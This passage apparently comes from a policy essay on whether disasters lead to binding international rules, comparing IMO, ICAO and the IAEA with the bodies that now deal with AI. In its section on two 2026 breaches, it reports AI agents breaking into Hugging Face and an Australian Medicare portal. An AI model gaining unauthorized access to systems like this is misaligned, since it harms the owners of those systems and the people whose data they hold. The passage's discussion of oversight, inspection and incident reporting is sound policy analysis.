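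The need for common standards may explain both the organizations and the binding rules. Ships and airliners need foreign ports and airports to accept their certificates, so countries gain from common standards even without a disaster. That gives them a reason both to maintain IMO and ICAO and to accept new rules there. A tailings dam stays in one country, so the government can set its own standard without needing other countries to accept it. Comparing shipping with mining therefore cannot show how much IMO itself contributes to the adoption of binding rules.

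### Powerful states that act first

A large country can also push others to act sooner by threatening to make its own rule. This threat works particularly well in shipping, because a country can refuse ships entry to its ports. Cowley gives examples from before any maritime organization existed. In 1846 Britain applied its collision rules to foreign ships in its waters. In 1863 the British and French administrations wrote fuller rules, which many other countries accepted and much of which still survived when Cowley was writing.

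A country that requires more expensive equipment or lighter loads than its competitors do puts its own shipowners at a disadvantage. It therefore has a reason to persuade other countries to adopt the same rule, and they have a reason to agree if the alternative is a different rule in every large port.

Oil tankers show how this pressure works. In 1973 an international conference rejected an American proposal to require double bottoms on new tankers. After a series of tanker accidents in and near American waters in the winter of 1976–77, the United States threatened to act alone, and IMO's members held a conference in February 1978. The resulting protocol to SOLAS entered into force in May 1981. According to Cowley's summary, it set new requirements on surveys, steering gear controls, radar and the use of inert gas to prevent explosions.

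On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Before IMO acted, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. It required new tankers trading with the United States to have double hulls, with a second steel skin around the cargo tanks, and set dates for retiring older ones. IMO's members then amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to require double hulls or an equivalent design.

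The EU used the same method. On 12 December 1999 the Erika, an old single-hulled tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Three months later the European Commission proposed to phase out single-hulled tankers in European ports on dates close to the American ones. IMO's members agreed on a faster global phase-out, and the EU adopted their timetable. In November 2002 another single-hulled tanker, the Prestige, broke up off Spain. This time the EU made its own stricter rule first, and IMO's members then brought their dates forward.

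| Tanker | Action outside IMO | IMO rule adopted | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | American law, August 1990 | March 1992 | July 1993 |
| Erika, December 1999 | Commission proposal, March 2000 | April 2001 | September 2002 |
| Prestige, November 2002 | EU regulation, July 2003 | December 2003 | April 2005 |

In all three cases the pressure came before the global rule, so IMO alone cannot explain the outcome. Many shipowners would have ordered double hulls anyway in order to trade with the United States. But the American law covered only ships that went there, while the MARPOL amendment, through tacit acceptance, applied to tankers of nearly every flag sixteen months after its adoption. IMO's members also changed the rule to allow another design, with a deck partway up the cargo tanks, which the United States refused to accept. It seems that governments agreed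 to act because of the pressure, and that the rule spread so far so quickly because of IMO.

The same pressure is much weaker where a country has nothing to withhold. After Fukushima, Switzerland and the EU could set stricter rules for their own reactors, but they could not stop American or Russian plants from running. Powerful states also use their influence to block rules. The United States led the opposition to the Swiss amendment and rejected the biological weapons protocol. Power is therefore an alternative explanation for both failures and successes, and the outcome depends on what the most powerful states want.

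### Rules that already existed in draft

Perhaps disasters lead quickly to binding rules when somebody has already drafted them, as with the treaties after Chernobyl and the stability rule after the Herald disaster. American interest in double bottoms was also at least sixteen years old when the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

However, a draft achieves little on its own, as the failure of the biological weapons protocol showed. The proposal for double bottoms failed in 1973, and a stronger version succeeded only after a major spill and an American law.

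When an organization helped write the draft of a rule, as the IAEA did before Chernobyl, the effect of having a draft can't be separated from the effect of having an organization. The two can be separated only when outsiders wrote the draft, as Austria did on landmines and Britain did on ferry doors. Those cases suggest that a determined government can do the drafting in an organization's place, at least when it has the money and the experts.

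Preparation can also take place outside an international organization. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute that inspected their plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, it became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in which companies around the world review each other's plants. The companies' scheme was voluntary, but it shows how a response to one accident can be ready to use after the next.

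### Sorting the disasters

The table sorts 27 disasters by whether the field had a rule-making body and whether states adopted a binding rule in response within six years. A rule-making body is a standing organization with a mandate for the problem, where members could adopt binding rules, even if each state then had to ratify them. The table counts only binding rules that were open to countries in every part of the world.

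| | Binding global rule adopted within six years | No such rule within six years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making body | Passenger ship fires of the 1960s, Amoco Cadiz, Herald of Free Enterprise, Exxon Valdez, Scandinavian Star, Estonia, Erika, Prestige, Chernobyl, Air France 447 (for beacons), MH370, Salisbury, SARS, COVID-19 | Three Mile Island, Tampomas II, Goiânia, Fukushima, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 |
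| No rule-making body | Solferino, Titanic, the ozone hole | Sverdlovsk, Bhopal, Sandoz, NotPetya, Brumadinho |

The Mine Ban Convention is missing because there was no single disaster to measure the time from. Ebola is in the upper right because it killed more than 11,000 people and led to calls for better preparation, but WHO's members adopted no new binding rule in the following six years.

States adopted a rule after 14 of the 19 disasters in fields with a rule-making body, and after three of the eight in fields without one. The difference fits the explanation, but these figures are not success rates, because the cases were not drawn at random from all the disasters that might have led to a rule. People remember and write about accidents partly because they changed the law, so disasters that didn't are easy to miss.

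Two disasters missing from the table show how much the choice of cases matters. In December 1987 the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with a tanker, and more than 4,000 people died, far more than on the Titanic. The ferry was on a domestic voyage, which SOLAS does not cover, and histories of the treaty do not usually trace any amendment to the collision. Adding ten ferry disasters like it would lower the top row from 14 out of 19 to 14 out of 29. The other missing disaster led to binding rules without a permanent international health organization. Doctors identified plague in Bombay in September 1896, and by March 1897 a conference in Venice had adopted a binding convention against its spread, ten years before states founded a permanent international office for public health.

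The labels also involve judgement. If the ILO counts as a rule-making body for chemical plants, Bhopal moves to the top row. If UNEP counts because it prepared the Montreal Protocol, so does the ozone hole. Counting entry into force instead of adoption removes four successes (the passenger ship fires, the Amoco Cadiz, the Scandinavian Star and the Titanic), leaving 11 out of 19 in the top row and two out of eight in the bottom. Eight of the 14 successes in the top row are shipping accidents, so that row is better evidence about IMO than about organizations in general.

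Comparisons within one field are more informative, because the industry, the risks and most of the governments stay roughly the same. The SOLAS amendments before and after tacit acceptance, and the adjustments and amendments to the Montreal Protocol, show the effect a procedure can have when the organization does not change. The four nuclear accidents show how much the response can vary under one organization, the IAEA.

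These comparisons hold the organization constant, though, so they show what else matters but not how much the organization contributes. The best way to measure that is to compare a single field before and after states founded an organization. Shipping allows this comparison, and the improvement there came with tacit acceptance rather than with the founding of IMO. An organization therefore seems to help most when its members have already agreed to such a procedure.

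## Which bodies could respond to an AI disaster now?

After a shipping disaster, IMO's members can use a procedure that treats silence as consent. No organization has a comparable procedure for AI safety. At least eight international bodies or groups deal with AI, but in December 2026 none could bind both the United States and China to a safety rule unless each country ratified it. Most AI systems come from those two countries, according to a UN finding cited in Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

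The table leaves out the European Union, which can make binding law but only for its own region.

| Body | Mandate on AI | Expertise | United States | China | Power to bind states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assess evidence; discuss policy | 40 independent experts | Yes, but voted against the panel | Yes | None |
| ITU | Telecommunications, and AI where it affects them | Strong on networks and radio | Yes | Yes | Binding treaties on radio and telecommunications; AI standards are voluntary |
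| ISO and IEC | Technical standards, including for AI | Engineers and company specialists | Yes, through its standards body | Yes, through its standards body | None, unless a law makes a standard compulsory |
| OECD | Economic policy, including AI | Policy analysts; records of AI incidents | Yes | No | Binding decisions possible; AI principles are soft law |
| UNESCO | Ethics of AI | Ethicists and policy advisers | Due to leave on 31 December 2026 | Yes | Can adopt conventions; its AI text is soft law |
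| Council of Europe AI convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | To come from its parties | Signed only | No | Will bind states that ratify |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Methods for testing advanced models | Strong | Yes | No | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Development, access and cooperation, civilian only | Not yet clear | No | Yes | No stated power to bind members |

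### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss policy.

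The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's members warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. They also found more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) describes these as inconsistent and seldom tested for effectiveness.

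The panel's job is to assess existing research, and it has no right to enter a company to find out why a system failed. It might in time give governments a shared account of the danger from AI, as UNEP's scientific committee did for the ozone layer. But UNEP had worked on ozone for ten years before states signed the Montreal Protocol.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs concluded that states still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings"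 about priorities. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He is right about the two bodies themselves, but the General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a vote, as it did on cybercrime in 2019. That treaty was ready for adoption five years later. The larger obstacle is probably American opposition. In September 2025, a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two states that voted against appointing the panel's members.

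### Older organizations with part of the mandate

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) includes nearly every state, among them the United States and China, and has some experience with binding rules. Every few years its members revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that keeps countries from interfering with each other's radio signals. ITU's standards on AI, however, are recommendations that states may ignore.

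ITU's members have also disagreed about how far its mandate extends. In 2012 they met in Dubai to revise a second binding treaty, on international telecommunications. Eighty-nine of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. The United States refused, partly because it feared the text would give governments more control over the internet. Any attempt to bring AI safety under ITU would probably revive that dispute.

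The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards. They aren't intergovernmental organizations, since their members are national standards bodies, some of them private. American and Chinese experts sit on their joint committee on AI. In December 2023 the two organizations published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how a company should manage AI, with written policies, risk assessments and internal audits.

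That standard is voluntary. The ISM Code for shipping companies was also voluntary until a new chapter of SOLAS made it compulsory, and states could do the same with an AI standard if they had a treaty to attach it to. Trade law already gives such standards some weight. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, although this rule does not oblige them to regulate AI.

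The OECD has 38 members, not including China. Its 2019 AI principles, revised in 2024, are soft law. It collects reports of AI incidents, which would be useful after an accident, and has proposed a common format for them. Its founding treaty also lets members adopt decisions that bind them, as they have done on chemical safety. But a decision needs the members' agreement, and a member that abstains is not bound.

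Almost every country belongs to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In 2021 its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Its General Conference can also adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority, but these bind only the states that ratify them. An AI safety convention would be far from UNESCO's usual work, and the United States has given notice that it will leave on 31 December 2026.

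The network of national AI safety institutes probably has the best technical knowledge. Nine governments and the EU formed it in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members, such as the British and American institutes, test advanced models before companies release them. The network has also run joint exercises on how to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. Its experts could help explain a disaster quickly, but the network has no treaty, no mandate to write rules and no Chinese member.

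### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, hosted the negotiations for the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that sets legal duties on AI and is open to states outside Europe. The negotiations took roughly two years, according to GPPi's *global ai regulation at a time of transformation* (2026), and several non-members took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. No disaster prompted the negotiations, which followed a 2019 call for common rules from the Council's parliamentary assembly.

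The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* lists the United States, Britain and the EU among those that signed. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. In August 2026 Magliveras found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. If there were still no ratifications in December, the convention was not in force 27 months after it opened for signature, whereas the nuclear notification convention took one month to enter into force.

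Ratification would not make the convention a safety code. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), an article in a North Carolina law journal, explains that the convention leaves the details to national law or later instruments. The convention excludes national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

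The convention's amendment procedure is also stricter than any form of explicit acceptance in shipping, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If states joined the convention and then wanted to add a rule after an accident, one slow parliament could delay it for all of them. They could write a separate protocol instead, but that too would bind only the states that ratified it.

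### China's new organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization. China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and more states joined afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. No G7 or EU country had signed when The Business Times published *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

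WAICO needs only three ratifications to start work. China became the first to ratify in November, according to its foreign ministry (quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*), and by then there were 38 founding members. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, according to Татар-информ's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it is unclear whether a third state had ratified by then.

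Its voting rules would suit a body that had to act after a disaster. According to Magliveras, the Council, on which the members sit, needs two-thirds of them for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. With only three members, two would be a quorum, and Magliveras warns that the organization would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

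It is much less clear what those votes could do. WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI technology with those that can supply it, training people, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and sharing good practice. One of its purposes is to address the risks of AI, but military uses are outside its mandate. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day adopt binding principles without a separate treaty. But none of the functions he lists lets the Council bind members, so such rules would need either a clear legal basis elsewhere in the agreement or new consent.

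The first summit, in Beijing, gave some idea of members' priorities. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair access to computing power and models, and one delegate condemned American and Israeli military use of AI.

If a Chinese AI system caused a disaster in several member countries, WAICO could bring them together with China, and they might agree on a response. If the system were American, members could discuss the disaster but could not impose any duty on the United States. Likewise, the other bodies that include the United States but not China could discuss a disaster caused by a Chinese system but could not impose any duty on China.

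### The European Union

The EU can bind its 27 members without asking each national parliament to ratify, and its AI Act binds companies directly. Like the Council of Europe convention, the Act was not a response to a disaster. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most duties starting later.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. If a company used more than 10^25 calculations to train such a model, the act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the act, a first report is due within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days of a death. Since August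 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The EU can make some changes through a procedure much like tacit acceptance. The Commission can alter the training threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. New duties or prohibitions generally require the full legislative process, which usually takes years. The EU could therefore apply its existing rules to more models quickly after a disaster, but it would need longer to write a new kind of rule.

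These rules also affect American and Chinese companies that want European customers, as European rules on single-hulled tankers affected foreign shipowners. But the pressure is limited, because if the EU banned a popular model, its own businesses would lose it too. A model can also do damage in Europe without being sold there. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, although the code asks companies to consider risks before release.

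### Two breaches in 2026

In July 2026, during a security test, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

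The companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its competitor Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier forms of training. In late September OpenAI again paused training its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report that month.

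No international body could have stopped a company's training within days, so voluntary action was faster. But each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, and its decision did not apply to competitors. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies went further and created an institute to inspect each other's plants.

Governments also began inquiries. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of the month an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot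 have caused it.

A national inquiry can be the first step to an international rule, as Britain's investigation of the Herald disaster was. An American or Australian inquiry into AI agents could produce equally useful findings, but the government would have to decide where to take them. The OECD and the network of safety institutes could study them, but without China. The UN Dialogue, which includes China, could discuss them, but none of these three bodies could turn them into a binding rule.

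On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord came eleven weeks after the first breach, but no other government is a party to it. It is a voluntary promise by companies, like the mining standard that followed the Brumadinho dam collapse.

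### The US–China channel

The only new arrangement between governments came out of a summit in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of super intelligence, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government published nearly the same text but called the subject "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprints both texts.

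This came only ten and a half weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but both governments referred to "the next exchange", so they must have begun talking earlier. The breach may have encouraged them to add an incident channel, and VOA cites it as an example of the danger, but neither government gave it as the reason in its statement.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. He said that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would also need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental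 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

After Chernobyl, negotiators left the threshold for a warning vague, but they had the IAEA to relay warnings. The US–China channel has no intermediary. It also has only two users, so neither government would have to warn Australia if an American or Chinese agent broke into an Australian system.

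The two governments have added some detail since October. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in charge. The channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

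Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This political understanding covers weapons and command, and would not have applied to either of the year's breaches.

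The talks depend heavily on the wider relationship between the United States and China. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the relationship might support little more than the September results. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also points to the US elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The new Congress could pass the kind of reporting law Triolo thinks the channel needs, but the president could veto it.

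### A weak test

States have adopted no binding global rule in response to the two breaches. This fits the view that such rules come mainly where a standing organization can adopt them, but it is weak evidence, chiefly because the incidents were so small. They were break-ins at a website and a health portal, and public reports mention no deaths. An organization with full powers over AI might also have done little about them. Even Three Mile Island led only to voluntary guidelines, although the IAEA already existed.

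Little time has also passed since the Hugging Face breach. The IAEA's members adopted two treaties 153 days after Chernobyl, and 153 days after the breach falls in mid-December 2026. The IAEA's response was the fastest in any of the fields with a rule-making body. IMO's members took 13 months after the Herald capsized, and ICAO's took 20 months after MH370 disappeared.

The breaches also weren't much of a problem between states. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, so American authorities could investigate both sides. The second crossed a border, but Australia and the United States are close allies with many other ways to talk. A similar breach of a Chinese hospital by an American agent, or of an American hospital by a Chinese agent, would test the new channel much harder.

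Much of what happened in 2026 would have happened without the attack on Hugging Face. The General Assembly had created its panel and Dialogue in 2025. The WAICO agreement was signed on 16 July, only three days after the attack ended, and China had proposed the organization a year earlier.

If the American position stayed the same, it would be unclear why even a much larger incident had produced no binding rule. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the country's lead in AI. Nobody formally offered the United States a binding rule in 2026, but it might have rejected one even at an existing AI organization, as it rejected the biological weapons protocol and the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety.

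## Must an AI organization exist before the disaster?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, "because that would get governments to regulate" (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Russell himself does not want to wait for a disaster. In February 2026, after 86 countries had endorsed voluntary measures at a summit in Delhi, he urged them to build on these with binding commitments (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

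Chernobyl is a doubtful precedent for AI, because the IAEA already existed in 1986 and had guidelines that governments could turn into treaties. AI today is closer to nuclear technology in 1945, when no such organization existed. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) recounts what followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. Five months later the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an organization with exclusive control of the whole field, from raw materials to power plants, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would instead spread civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build weapons. The IAEA's Statute entered into force in July 1957, almost twelve years after the bombings.

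Röhrlich adds, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, that the shock of 1945 did not simply convince leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not stop it. Eisenhower's proposal also aimed to win acceptance for nuclear technology and to shape the postwar order.

Chesterman thinks that if states have no duty to report AI emergencies when the first one happens, they will probably create that duty soon afterwards. But they would also have to create other global institutions "in a hurry" to prevent a second emergency. To avoid that rush, they could found a dedicated AI organization now or widen the mandate of an existing one. They could also write a framework convention with annexes that are easy to amend, or keep draft texts and expert networks ready without creating a new body.

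### A new organization

Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA. Advanced countries would share the benefits of AI, and in return all members would accept prohibitions on weapons that lack meaningful human control, systems that people might be unable to control or contain, and systems that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. A board of member states would oversee the agency. In an emergency, the agency would receive warnings and coordinate the response. Chesterman doubts that a government would promptly report its own runaway system, especially if others might never identify it as the source.

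*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an Advanced AI Governance Organization modelled on ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The organization would write safety standards and help governments apply them, and it might also monitor compliance. Governments could report on themselves, the organization could check national regulators as ICAO and IMO do, or inspectors could visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

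Another proposal uses trade to persuade states to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A summary by three of them, Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, explains that it could start with a few major states agreeing on minimum standards. The organization would check whether each member's laws and enforcement met those standards. Members would have to ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Outsiders would then have a commercial reason to join, much as shipowners did to buy double-hulled tankers once the United States required them. The organization would have no authority over military or intelligence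 systems.

The most serious objection to all three proposals is that the countries that matter most may not join. At the Delhi summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The trade ban would be powerful if the United States and its allies used it, because they control much of the supply of advanced chips. If the United States and China both stayed outside, members would have to ban goods containing American and Chinese AI, and would probably hurt their own economies more than either of those countries' economies. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involve AI, since a company might have used it only to design a product or run a warehouse.

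Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would start with a forum for policy debate and let it take on more regulation as support grew. They accept that a body with binding powers would suit the task better, but they see no consensus for one. Chesterman objects that such modest proposals offer neither enforcement nor universal membership. Their approach has some historical support, though, since the IAEA's voluntary guidelines and UNEP's work on ozone both prepared the way for treaties.

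Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a gradual route in more detail. The existing network of AI safety institutes would test the most advanced models and develop common safeguards. The network would grow into an agency that monitored whether states applied those safeguards, and would later try out inspections of data centres. Only countries with certified regulation could import the best AI chips. Belfield thinks this might take years or decades, so a disaster could easily come first.

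Political support for a new body grew in 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call endorsed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems reach defined levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by November. A candidate for UN secretary-general has also called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate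 for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that IAEA-style inspections depend on the physics of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is software with many ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an open-source model. RSIS's commentary *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) supports an international AI agency, but it also notes that a nuclear plant is enormous, whereas criminals could use AI from any ordinary office.

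Belfield replies that the largest models do leave a physical trail. Companies train them in huge data centres full of scarce chips, and many of the steps in making those chips can each be done by only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. His argument holds for training the largest models, though Afina and Lewis's holds better for copying and using a model afterwards. Belfield concedes that his case would weaken if companies learned to train advanced models with much less computing power or to spread the work over many sites. Counting chips might also reveal a secret training run without showing how the finished model behaves.

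Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and that moving too fast to control it could do harm. Three years later, AI agents broke into real systems. Those breaches make loss of control less hypothetical, but they do not show that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The lack of such evidence still matters politically. States had the example of Hiroshima when they founded the IAEA, and Chesterman agrees that without comparable evidence they will find meaningful rules on AI hard to accept.

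Röhrlich writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because governments disagreed about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. They settled the question by negotiation, and in her account they adopted the rules that enough states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available. Her history weakens a common argument against comparing AI with nuclear technology, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not.

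The differences between AI and nuclear power matter less for some rules than for others. A ban on training certain models would need inspectors who could detect violations, but a duty to warn other countries about an accident does not. The Chernobyl conventions do not provide for inspectors.

### A wider mandate for an existing body

Governments usually try an existing organization before they create a new one, as Jupille, Mattli and Snidal found in trade. Ho and colleagues, who include Snidal, leave open whether existing or new bodies should do the work they describe. Afina and Lewis want an international agency to collect evidence on AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on the climate. They suggest that ITU could do this, because its members already revise binding radio rules at regular conferences and could keep up with a changing technology.

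Chesterman thinks ITU could be a useful place to discuss norms but should not run anything. He expects a larger role for ITU to meet the same kind of resistance as proposals for it to replace ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet domain names. The United States refused to sign ITU's telecommunications treaty in 2012, which suggests he is right. Widening an organization's mandate also requires its members' consent, so a country that opposes a new AI organization can oppose giving the same powers to an existing one.

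Existing organizations could respond to some AI disasters without a wider mandate. If an AI system crashed an airliner by misjudging a landing, ICAO's mandate would cover the accident, because its Council can set safety standards whether a pilot or a computer is in control. If an AI system steered a ferry onto rocks, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee could amend the technical part of SOLAS by tacit acceptance. IMO's members have already been working on a code for autonomous ships.

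Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to an airline, a ferry operator and a hospital, and a single flaw causes accidents in all three. ICAO's members could require tests before airlines use the model, and IMO's members could do the same for ships. Neither organization could set general rules for how the company trains its models or when it may release them, and neither covers the hospital. An AI agent that breaks into a website would also be outside both mandates. Existing organizations can therefore regulate AI as part of something they already oversee, but they can't address dangers that the model poses wherever people use it.

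### A framework convention with annexes

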